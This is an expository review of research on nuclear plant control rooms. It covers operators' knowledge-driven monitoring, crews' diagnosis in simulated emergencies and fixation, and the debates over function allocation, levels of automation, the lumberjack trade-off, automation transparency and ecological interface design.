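Much of this noise comes from normal work. On any given day, a large plant has some equipment out for maintenance, some under test and a few faulty sensors, all of which can set off alarms that need no response. A low-flow alarm on a pump is expected if the maintenance crew has shut the pump down, but the same alarm on the pump next to it could signal a serious problem. An operator can tell the two apart only by knowing what is going on in the plant that day.

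### Finishing the design

Operators at both plants also altered the control room to suit the day's conditions. Roth calls this "finishing the design", because the operators supplied what the designers had left out or could not have known.

Some of these changes removed distractions. When a reading hovers around its alarm limit, the alarm comes and goes even though nothing important has happened. An operator can shift the limit slightly so that the alarm sounds again only if the reading really moves. Other changes created information. An operator filling a tank can use a fault alarm as a timer by setting it to sound shortly before the tank is full. Operators also made important instruments stand out, for example by leaving one chart recorder's door open in a row of identical recorders. Anyone walking past can see that this recorder needs watching, so the operator no longer has to remember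 it.

These practices also have risks. For example, if an operator moves an alarm limit and forgets to restore it, the next shift has an alarm that no longer matches its label. The field studies can show that operators used these practices and why they found them useful, but not how many faults the operators would have caught or missed without them.

### Monitoring driven by knowledge

The researchers built these observations into a model centred on knowledge-driven monitoring, in which operators look at an instrument because their own understanding of the plant gives them a reason to. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) had distinguished this from data-driven and procedure-driven monitoring in an earlier simulator study, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. Monitoring is data-driven when something conspicuous, such as an alarm, attracts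 the operator's attention, and procedure-driven when a written step requires a reading.

Suppose an operator learns at shift handover that one of two cooling pumps is out of service. The operator expects the other pump to run a little hotter than usual and checks its temperature without being prompted. If the reading is as expected, the operator becomes more confident in this picture of the plant. If it is higher than expected, the operator has to find out why. The sensor may be wrong, other work in the plant may explain the rise, or the pump may be failing. The operator might then put the temperature on a trend display or set a tighter alarm limit to make the next check easier.

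Operators who monitor like this can find a problem well before it triggers an alarm. But they choose where to look based on their current understanding of the plant, so if that understanding is wrong, they may look in the wrong place.

Operators cannot always say what prompted them to act. Woods and Hollnagel describe a team that, in the year after Three Mile Island, watched crews handle faults in a full-scope simulator, a replica control room driven by a model of the whole plant. One operator kept moving to the reactor controls at the right moment, but the observers couldn't see how he knew to go there, and he gave only vague answers when they asked. His cue turned out to be the sound of mechanical counters that displayed the positions of the control rods and clicked as the rods moved. Clicking when the rods should have been still meant that the automation was responding to something.

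This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that operators may not mention a cue they use every day when interviewed, and the Canadian studies relied partly on interviews. It also shows that a plant can lose such cues when it replaces old equipment. A screen can display the rod positions more accurately than a mechanical counter, but it doesn't make the clicks that operators listened for.

### What computer displays changed

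Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001), in *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, continued the research in a newer, computer-based control room, where they observed eleven operators for about 88 hours in total. These operators used much the same strategies as those in the older rooms, but in most cases carried them out differently. For example, instead of leaving a recorder door open, an operator can keep a chosen trend on display all shift.

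*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a conference paper on the same observations, explains the difference in terms of degrees of freedom, the number of ways an operator can arrange the information. A hard-wired panel always shows everything in a fixed place, so operators have to add flexibility that the designers didn't provide. A computer system offers far more possible displays than anyone can look at, so operators have to narrow them down to the few that suit the situation. To do this, they need to know more about the interface, such as which displays exist and how to call them up, in addition to knowing the plant. The paper also found that operators actively kept their workload manageable.

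The extra knowledge takes effort that an operator could otherwise spend on the plant. But 88 hours among eleven operators is about eight hours each, which leaves little chance of seeing a serious fault. The newer plant also had more automation than the other two, so comparing the plants can't isolate the effect of the screens.

### Emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover

By the early 1990s, the NRC had reason to think that operators' own understanding might still matter in an emergency, even though written procedures prescribe nearly every check and action. It had funded a computer program that simulated how an operator diagnoses a fault, and researchers had compared the program with crews of training instructors. The program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. The instructors spent much of their time working through the procedures,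 but still did some of their own diagnosis whenever the steps demanded less of them. Because only one two-person crew had faced each event, the NRC commissioned a larger study.

Roth and colleagues ran their scenarios on the training simulators of two pressurised water reactors. Eleven crews from each plant took part, half of them regular shift crews and half made up of administrative staff with current licences. Each plant used its own versions of two emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyse. The researchers videotaped the sessions and noted everything the crews said or did that the current procedure step did not call for.

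The first emergency began with a leak from the primary loop into the residual heat removal system, which cools the core after shutdown and has pipes built for much lower pressure. A relief valve in that system released water into a tank inside the containment building. The tank burst, and radiation alarms sounded. An ordinary leak inside containment also causes these symptoms, so the crews ended up following the procedure for one. Meanwhile, the pressure in the heat removal system kept rising until, at the first plant, a pipe burst in a neighbouring building.

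Shortly before the reactor tripped, an alarm for high pressure in the heat removal system sounded along with many others. Five of the eleven crews at the first plant noticed it, which gave them a reason to check that system's gauges and so a chance to stop the leak before the pipe burst. All five checked the gauges, although no procedure step required it, and four identified the problem early. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four learned of the problem only when an instructor, playing an operator in the other building, phoned with a report or a strong clue.

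The crews eventually reached a step in the procedure whose only instruction was to "identify and isolate the leakage". One crew that had missed the alarm and never received the phone call reached this step almost half an hour after the trip. The supervisor gathered everyone around the piping diagrams. They first suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps and closed a valve to test this, but the pressure kept falling. Someone then found the early alarm from the heat removal system in the printed alarm log. An operator suggested that water was leaking backwards through one-way valves. To stop the leak, the crew would have to take one of the emergency cooling pumps out of service during a loss of coolant. They worked out that the pressure was still too high for that pump to deliver any water, consulted the shift supervisor and a manager on call, and decided to go ahead.

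Eight of the eleven crews ended with an explanation that accounted for all the symptoms. Two believed there were two separate leaks, and one knew only that something was wrong with the heat removal system. Ten considered closing the valve that would isolate the system, but four of these delayed, three because no procedure included that step.

Even a simple question in a written procedure could require a diagnosis. In one step, meant to detect a broken steam or feedwater line, the crew checks whether the pressure in every steam generator is "stable or increasing". If the answer is "no", they return to the start of the procedure. Six crews reached this step with pressures falling because they were cooling the plant themselves. The literal answer was "no", which would have sent them round in a loop. Five of the six answered "yes" and moved on, as their training had taught them to do in that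 situation.

The second emergency was a complete loss of feedwater. Under the procedure for this, the crew briefly opens the pressuriser's relief valve to lower the pressure. In the simulation the valve then leaked even though its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The pressure and water level fell, but the crews' efforts to restore cooling would also have lowered them, since water contracts as it cools. Most crews realised that cooling alone could not explain everything they saw, and found the leak without guidance from the procedures.

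The crews did less well when a procedure gave them discretion. At the first plant, an early step was to block the automatic start of emergency injection, with a note that crews might need to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Injection would replace the lost water but could delay the recovery of feedwater. Most crews did not recognise that the choice was theirs, and few showed any sign of weighing the two risks. The majority let conditions worsen until the plant met a more explicit criterion.

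At the second plant, the crews recovered feedwater but then had to return to an earlier procedure, where some steps would have undone the recovery. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps. But two crews also decided against emergency injection because they attributed the falling pressure to cooling, when the relief valve was leaking. Operators' own assessments can therefore lead them to skip necessary steps as well as harmful ones.

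### Did the crews need to diagnose anything?

Roth and colleagues concede that a crew following the procedures by rote would eventually have prevented severe core damage in all these scenarios, because the procedures protect the core whatever the fault. But without a diagnosis, the plant would have been in a much worse state by then. In one scenario, the water level in the reactor vessel would have dropped below 40 per cent.

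Writing better procedures would solve the problem with the step about the leakage, which needed only more detail. It is harder to do for the second plant's version of the leak, where a suitable procedure already existed but the crews could not always reach it. Whether they could depended on which symptoms had appeared by the time they got to a particular step, so a procedure writer would have to anticipate the order of events as well as the events themselves.

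Roth and colleagues prefer a third view, that operators need to understand the situation because nobody can write a procedure for everything, though they accept that their results do not settle the question. They designed the scenarios to include situations the procedures did not fully cover, so the study shows what crews do in such situations but not how often they arise. Roth also prepared the transcripts herself and could count only what crew members said or visibly did, so a crew that understood the leak without discussing it would look like one that had missed it.

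The case for operators' understanding is still strong, because the crews used it both to follow the procedures and to depart from them. They looked ahead, went back to earlier steps and kept several procedures open at once, and designers of computerised procedures would need to allow for this. But operators who are expected to diagnose faults may still get the diagnosis wrong. In every scenario, at least one crew, roughly a tenth of the total, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it.

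### Fixation

Some crews form a wrong diagnosis and keep it even as evidence against it builds up. Woods called this fixation. In 1984 he published an analysis of 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear crews. According to a later summary by the psychologist James Reason, the crews noticed about half of their errors in carrying out actions, such as operating the wrong control, but none of their own misdiagnoses. Those were discovered only when someone else took a new look at the situation.

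Woods and the Belgian psychologist Véronique De Keyser later described several forms of fixation. Some people hold on to one explanation and fit every new reading into it. Others try one explanation after another but never consider the right one. A third group insists that nothing is seriously wrong and blames the instruments.

Knowledge-driven monitoring helps explain why fixation is hard to escape. A crew that believes the pressure is falling because of cooling will look at the readings that concern cooling, and these will mostly agree with its belief. Operators also cannot abandon an explanation whenever one reading contradicts it, because sensors fail, and a crew that changed its mind at every odd reading would never finish dealing with anything. It is hard to judge when there have been too many odd readings to dismiss.

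If a fresh view helps correct a wrong diagnosis, crews should do better when another member questions the first one. Roth and colleagues found some support for this in three crews that replaced an implausible explanation of the leak with a better one. Each time, the better idea came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first. They treat this as suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In a crew of five whose members are all equally likely to have the second idea, someone else will have it four times out of five, so the chance of this happening in all three crews is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one half. Woods's evidence is stronger, as is the example of Three Mile Island, where a recent arrival suggested closing the second valve.

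### Procedures and actual work

Outside emergencies, too, operators' work differs from procedures. *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006) reports a study of five crews from a large pressurised water reactor in Brazil. The researchers spent 24 hours in the control room during a shutdown, tests and a startup, and another 16 hours watching simulator training. Four analysts each followed one licensed operator, who carried a small recorder. The researchers focused on what they called micro-incidents, in which something disrupts normal operation and the crew departs from the prescribed way of working.

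During the shutdown, the work schedule called for instrument tests to start just after the reactor tripped, at about 11:30 p.m. The test procedure required the reactor to be cold, which would take at least another six hours. The supervisor asked the technician why the reactor had to be cold, got no clear answer and let the tests begin. Alarms sounded repeatedly, and the automation started to block important equipment, including the system that removes heat from the reactor. One operator said the crew could not tell whether the tests or a real fault had caused the stoppages. The supervisor halted the tests at 2:00 a.m., tried again at 4:00 and gave up at 5:15.

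Later in the shutdown, an operator switched off two coolant pumps as the procedure required. The pressure unexpectedly rose from 33 to 36 bar. An automatic interlock set at 34 bar then blocked one of the three circuits cooling the reactor. One operator had seen this before and knew that spraying water into the pressuriser would lower the pressure. The crew did this, and the pressure fell. As far as Carvalho and colleagues could tell, operators passed this knowledge only to one another. Nobody had changed the procedure or asked whether the interlock was set too tightly.

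Conflicts like these arise partly because different people write the documents at different times. Before the startup, another crew found that a test procedure required them to disconnect a pump electrically, although its outlet valve was already closed and locked. Disconnecting the pump would have meant repeating an eight-hour test they had done the day before. They discussed it for about twenty minutes, checked the engineering diagrams and left the pump connected. The procedure did not give a reason for the requirement, so they had to guess what its author had been worried about.

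Interruptions make all this harder. In two hours at the start of the shutdown, the reactor operator answered 30 telephone calls. About half were from people asking about the state of the plant, and another 40 per cent had nothing to do with operating it. An operator who stops halfway through a checklist to answer the phone may start again at the wrong line.

Carvalho and colleagues argue that the crews' departures from the rules should count as skilled adjustments to situations the designers had not anticipated, not as violations. They think such adjustments are safe as long as the crew understands the state of the plant. The interlock case supports their argument well. The instrument tests are less convincing, because the supervisor said afterwards that he should not have authorised them and had done so because the shutdown was short. Once the outcome is known, it is also easier to judge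 whether a crew understood the plant well enough. In another incident, a crew raised the reactor's power by 5 per cent to see whether an unstable reading would settle, and it did. The researchers call this a success, but if it had failed, an investigator could have called the same decision reckless.

In a simulator exercise, a crew was about to reduce the pressure to 80 bar, as the emergency procedure directed, when an instructor stopped them and told them to check a graph of pressure against temperature first. The operators understood the physical reason at once, but answered that they would be in serious trouble if they did not follow the procedure.

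Some of the difficulties were specific to that control room. *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies* (Carvalho, Santos and Vidal, 2008) describes an operator who had to hold a key in position for about thirty minutes during a test because it had no latch, and a leaking tank that could have caused a trip but had no alarm in the control room. The plant had opened in 2000 with instruments bought some twenty years earlier, and a modern control room might avoid such problems. But new screens would not resolve a disagreement between a work schedule and a test procedure, or show operators why a pump has to be disconnected. Several changes the researchers proposed in 2006 needed no new equipment in the control room. They wanted the plant to translate its procedures from English into the operators' own language, have a senior operator help with work permits during shutdowns,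 and hire enough people to end twelve-hour shifts.

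## How should work be divided between operators and automation?

The interlock that surprised the Brazilian crew was there because someone had decided that a machine, not an operator, would block the cooling circuit at 34 bar. Engineers call this function allocation, which means deciding which tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both. They make most of these decisions years before a crew sees the control room.

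### Comparing people with machines

The oldest method is to assign each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list for designers of air traffic control. The group thought people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and using judgement. They thought machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. By this method, a machine should trip the reactor, because the trip has to happen within seconds, and a person should judge whether an odd reading comes from maintenance work.

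Nuclear guidance turned the comparison into a procedure. In a method that the NRC published in 1983 as NUREG/CR-3331, designers first make the allocations that are mandatory, for example because of a regulation. They then compare how well a person and a machine could perform each remaining function. The international standard for control room design, IEC 60964, also has designers analyse the plant's functions and assign them to people or machines. NRC staff review new designs using NUREG-0711, which goes beyond Fitts by requiring applicants to also consider the operators' duty to monitor automatic functions and take over when those functions fail.

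The comparison depends on knowing how well people will perform in a plant that does not exist yet. Harold Price, who helped develop the 1983 method, wrote in 1985 that the comparison would require large quantities of performance data, calibrated to each new design, and that such data did not exist "and they probably never will". Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Halden, quote him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and think he has been proved right.

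Fitts's list also suggests that each task goes wholly to one side. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels in between. In the version that became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 up it acts on its own and reports less and less of what it has done.

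A single scale of automation combines two kinds of help, though a plant can have plenty of one and none of the other. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, separated the part of a computer that directs automatic subsystems from the part that answers the operator's questions and gives advice. He compared them to a command staff and a research staff.

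In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore rated automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Researchers now often use the term "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more of a stage or takes over a later one. A display that predicts the water level in a steam generator automates some analysis. A procedure system that picks the next step has a higher degree of automation, and one that also opens a valve has a higher one still.

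### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people controlling industrial processes, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating as much as possible can make the operator's job harder. She considered a designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them by automating every task that he or she can specify. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it cannot handle a situation. Both require abilities that people maintain by running the plant themselves.

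One of these is manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner makes it oscillate. Without practice, experienced operators lose their feel for when to make an adjustment and how large to make it. An operator who has left the feedwater to a controller for a year may remember that the water level dips after cold water goes in, but misjudge how long to wait. If the level then behaves oddly, it is hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or the operator has made a mistake. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

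The operator's knowledge deteriorates too. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have.

Someone controlling a plant by hand also builds up knowledge of its current state, mostly predictions and plans, such as which tank will need attention in ten minutes. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this knowledge. An operator who is called in suddenly and must respond to a failure at once has to act without it.

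Bainbridge thought operators could not fully monitor automation. A company installs a computer because it can weigh more variables than a person can, and faster. The operator therefore can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a steam generator tube starts to leak, letting water from the primary loop into the steam generator. The level controller reduces the feedwater by the same amount, so the level stays normal. An operator who looks only at the level sees nothing wrong, although the feedwater flow no longer matches the steam flow. Bainbridge wanted automation to detect unusual changes like this and to make its own failures obvious.

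Bainbridge also relied on the laboratory studies of vigilance. These apply less well to nuclear plants, because the operators whom Roth, Vicente and their colleagues observed were rarely just watching. But these operators had a lot to follow up, and they would have less in a more reliable plant. Bainbridge expected this, and suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

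She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, giving the pressurised water reactor as an example, and did not conclude that engineers should automate less. If engineers could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. For slower failures, operators could practise responses on a simulator until they were automatic, which would give them time to think. She also suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift.

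The nuclear industry has followed the advice on simulators more than most industries, and American crews typically spend one week in every five or six in training. But simulators can only reproduce faults that someone has anticipated. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them to provide intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Hollnagel and Dekker have since extended her idea to human factors engineering in general, including its reliance on training and procedures.

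### Does a machine simply replace part of the work?

Sidney Dekker and Woods made a broader objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for Fitts's list, from "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that the list treats the strengths of people and machines as fixed, and assumes that a designer can swap one for the other without changing the rest of the work. In their view, a new machine changes the work because people have to set it up, learn its modes, interpret what it is doing and coordinate with it. People also develop new strengths and weaknesses in the process.

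For example, computers are better than people at keeping their place in an emergency procedure, so by Fitts's list a computer should do it. But a supervisor who reads the steps aloud also tells the operators which step the crew is on and what comes next. If the supervisor can get readings from a screen without asking the operators, they may hear less and have fewer chances to object. A designer who compared only error rates in place-keeping would miss this effect on communication.

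Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014. They judged it by standards for scientific theories, such as simplicity, plausibility and generality, and concluded that it captures the most important regularity in automation, that a function should be automated when the machine does it better. The reactor trip supports their view, since nobody proposes returning it to operators to keep them in practice. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because de Winter and Dodou mostly explain which tasks to automate, while Dekker and Woods ask what happens to the remaining work.

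David Kaber, an engineer who studies levels of automation, has defended the scales on practical grounds. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he concedes that experiments on the scales conflict, but he finds them handy and wants to refine them. He also argues that designers should keep using them until researchers have something better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that more than 65 years of imprecise predictions is enough. They suspect, as the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan did in 1963, that the concepts are wrong and that more data will not help.

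They also describe practitioners who tried the scales and gave up. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in levels, then dropped the ranking because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. At a 2014 oil-drilling workshop, a software architect whose technical group had discussed the scales over five or six meetings asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody did. Car makers and regulators do use a six-level scale for automated driving, although it leaves out automatic emergency braking. These examples concern whether a scale is convenient for describing a machine, and a convenient scale could still be a poor guide to how operators will perform.

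### The predicted trade-off

The best-known prediction is the lumberjack effect, which Wickens and his colleagues call by that name because taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it should also reduce situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next) and worsen performance when the automation fails.

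If this is right, the best degree of automation depends on how often it fails. Suppose more automation saves an amount *G* each time it works, costs an extra *L* each time it fails, and fails with probability *p*. It is worth having on average if

$$p < \frac{G}{G + L}$$

If automation saves one minute when it works and loses nineteen when it fails, it has to fail less than one time in twenty to be worthwhile. If there is no trade-off, *L* is zero and more automation is always worthwhile by this calculation. A reactor is a harder case because a failure may do far more harm than wasting minutes, and an average is a poor guide to a rare disaster.

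Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction in 2014 by combining 18 studies. They made two separate rankings of the conditions in each study, one by degree of automation and one by outcome, and treated outcomes as tied if they did not differ significantly. They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. If a study compares three degrees of automation, and performance is equally good at the upper two and worse at the lowest, the rankings agree on two pairs of conditions and disagree on none. Three pairs differ in automation and two in outcome, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

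*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a 2014 analysis in which higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This boundary matters for decision aids, including those that recommend an answer.

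The method ignores how large each effect was, and small studies often produce ties because they cannot detect a difference. Only four of the 18 studies used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at these four separately and found that routine performance improved with automation in one, got worse in another and did not change in the other two. Wickens and colleagues agree that the shortage of real operators was a drawback.

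### Tests in nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four experiments on nuclear simulators. In one from 1998, three experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning checked the classification against records of what the controllers, protections and other automatic devices had done. They tried counting actions, adding up durations and subtracting the crew's manual work, and found they could justify almost any classification.

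For example, suppose an automatic controller adjusts one valve 200 times in one scenario, while in another an automatic program starts four pumps once each. The first scenario is more automated if we count actions, but the second is more automated if we count components.

In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when the operators had lost track of events, using performance scores, video, interviews and a button that an expert observer pressed when a crew seemed unaware of what was happening. They found 17 probable cases, and 127 in which the operators seemed to be following events. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This is weak evidence against the trade-off, because the study was exploratory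 and did not compare high automation with a lower degree.

The other two experiments varied the automation of procedures directly. In a French simulator in 2002, participants worked more efficiently on routine tasks with automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. It is unclear how well these results apply to licensed operators. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in one place, but elsewhere describe them as mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

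The second procedure experiment, at Halden in the same year, is the most important. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported it as a test of the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews ran procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear.

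The rise in situation awareness is less solid than it first looks. Jamieson and Skraaning give an effect size of 0.30, which is large, but it comes from a test for a steady trend across the four conditions. The overall test gave *F*(3, 63) = 2.68, with a *p*-value of 0.05. The usual measure of effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once other known sources are set aside:

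$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{3 \times 2.68}{3 \times 2.68 + 63} \approx 0.11$$

The analysis also appears to have used several scores per crew, probably one from each operator, since eight crews with one score per condition would give only 21, not 63. Operators in a crew see the same events and talk to each other, so their scores are not fully independent.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the experiment. The most damaging is that the scenarios involved a plant valve that failed to close, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails, for instance by suggesting a wrong step. It would be unsurprising if a working aid helped a crew deal with a broken valve.

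They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, in which operators judged how important various plant parameters were at that moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the measure had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. This shows that it measures something, though not necessarily knowledge of the plant's current state.

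The study also did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare gains in normal operation with losses after a failure. The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since the operators reported more difficulty keeping track of the procedure as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance scores showed no matching decline.

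The remaining objection is that eight crews may be too few. Consider a simple comparison in which each crew handles a fault once with low and once with high automation. If the differences in response time vary between crews with a standard deviation of four minutes, the 95 per cent margin of error on the average difference is

$$2.36 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 3.3 \text{ minutes}$$

So even if the crews were equally fast on average, the result would still be compatible with automation delaying them by three minutes. If the true delay were two minutes, the experiment would find a significant difference a little under one time in four. These figures are illustrative, but they show why finding "no significant effect" does not establish "no effect". To support a claim of no effect, researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a delay is harmless, then show that even the longest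 delay within the margin of error is smaller than that.

Other studies with realistic tasks give the trade-off some support. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based nuclear procedures and found that more automation brought better performance and lower workload, but poorer situation awareness. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested railway signalling experts at three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) still treated loss of situation awareness as a possible risk to investigate in computer-based nuclear procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning have good reason to warn designers against applying results from students to licensed crews, but their experiments do not show that such crews are immune when the automation fails.

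### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators lose track because automation works out of sight, an obvious remedy is to show them what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Researchers call the degree to which automation does this its transparency. Halden had studied the idea early on. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) described two experiments on how operators handled automation malfunctions. One of the two interfaces gave explicit information about the automation.

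Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. In two, the displays showed the activity of automation attached to individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, interlocks and protections, and the crews seemed to perform better with this information. In the third, automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

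One possible reason is that operators already have a use for information about a component. A crew that cannot start a pump, for example, wants to know whether an interlock is blocking it. Displays about automation that runs the whole procedure give the crew more to read while they watch the plant. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, say that transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks in the 2009 Halden experiment. That experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, and the operators were new to this kind of automation, so it can't establish that transparency fails whenever automation runs procedures.

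Results outside the nuclear industry are also mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a military model in which a machine shows its goals, then its reasoning, then its predictions. More transparency sometimes improved task performance and trust, but its effects on workload were mostly weak, and its few effects on situation awareness were small. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that people decided faster and checked the automation less when it was more transparent. Less checking saves time but makes it easier to miss the automation's mistakes.

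Some designers deliberately hide automation. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without the driver having to understand how. Boeing took a similar approach with a 737 MAX system that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle, leaving it out of the pilots' manual and transition training. In two accidents that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor activated the system repeatedly, and the pilots struggled against automation they could not identify. Hiding automation is reasonable only if the person never has to correct it, and Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would not have to.

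### Designing for coordination

Boeing's pilots needed to know that the system was acting and how to stop it. A list of which tasks a pilot or a computer performs better would not include either need. Dekker and Woods therefore wanted designers to ask how people and automation will work together. Roth and several co-authors set out a method for allocating functions along these lines in 2019, and *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* (Kovesdi, 2023) adapts it to American plants. Designers analyse what the work demands, consider several ways of distributing it, examine how people and automation depend on each other in each, then weigh the trade-offs.

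The dependencies are what a comparison of abilities leaves out. Matthew Johnson and his colleagues, who design robots to work with people, look for three things: whether each party can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do, and redirect it. For the feedwater system during a startup, part of such an analysis might look like this:

| Situation | Who depends on whom | What they need to know | Who can redirect whom |
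|---|---|---|---|
| Power is rising steadily | The operator relies on the controller to hold the level | The operator needs the target level, valve position and flows; the controller needs a signal that power is changing | The operator can change the target |
| The valve is almost fully open | The controller can do little more unless the operator slows the power increase | The operator needs to know how much room the valve has left | The operator can hold power steady or take over the valve |
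| Two level sensors disagree | The controller relies on the operator to judge which is right | The operator needs to know which sensor the controller is using | The operator can switch sensors or take over |
| The level reaches the trip limit | The operator relies on the protection system to shut the reactor down | The operator needs to know which limit was reached | The operator could have tripped the reactor earlier, but cannot cancel the trip |

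The controller has the same rank on a scale of automation levels in the first three rows, but the operator needs different information in each. The warning in the second row would help with Bainbridge's problem of hidden faults, because the operator learns that the controller is nearing the limit of what it can correct while the level it controls still looks normal.

The table assumes that operators will redirect the automation when they should, but it is hard to predict when people will step in. One plan is to give the computer more work whenever the operator is busy. Bainbridge cites an older study in which people did nearly the reverse, leaving most of the work to the computer when they had little to do and overriding it much more often when they were busy. She also stresses that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or responsibility becomes as unclear as in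 a badly organised human team.

Having several operators in a control room further complicates the division of work. While designing for highly automated plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to ask whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with one that represents them all. They also had to decide whether one operator should communicate with it or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. Whether the crew can follow the exchange affects who can catch a mistake, because an operator who never sees an instruction to the automation cannot question it.

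Parts of the coordination approach are already in use. Kovesdi describes a major digital upgrade to safety systems at an American plant, where analysts used Rasmussen's decision ladder to trace the operators' main decisions during specific faults, then derived performance criteria from those decisions for the manual actions that the upgrade affected. The wider framework was still a proposal in 2023. To find out whether it produces better control rooms than Fitts's list, researchers would need to build the same system both ways and test many more than eight crews across the two versions, including when the automation fails.

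## Can displays make the plant's physics visible enough to reason with?

A good level controller keeps the level steady even when something is wrong, which hides the most obvious reason for an operator to overrule it. In Bainbridge's example of the leaking steam generator, the leak shows up in the relation between two flows. A conventional panel has a gauge for each flow, but the operator has to think of comparing them. Hollnagel and Lind saw this as a general fault of control rooms. The instruments showed the state of individual parts, and operators had to infer what the parts were achieving together, which is hardest in an emergency.

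Rasmussen wanted displays to supply that missing information directly. To decide what to show, he needed a way to describe both a plant's purposes and its physical equipment, such as pumps.

### One steam generator, five descriptions

His abstraction hierarchy describes the same plant several times over, each time in different terms. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, give five levels for industrial processes. For a steam generator and its feedwater system, they could look like this:

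| Level | What it describes | Steam generator and feedwater system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Remove heat from the primary loop, supply steam to the turbine, keep radioactive coolant out of the steam |
| Abstract function | Balances of mass and energy | Water in, steam out and the change in what is stored; heat from the primary loop and heat carried off by the steam |
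| Generalised function | Processes | Pumping, preheating, boiling, separating droplets from steam |
| Physical function | Components, their states and limits | Pumps, tubes and the feedwater valve; how far the valve is open and how much it can pass |
| Physical form | Location and appearance | The room the valve is in, the route of a pipe, a puddle under a joint |

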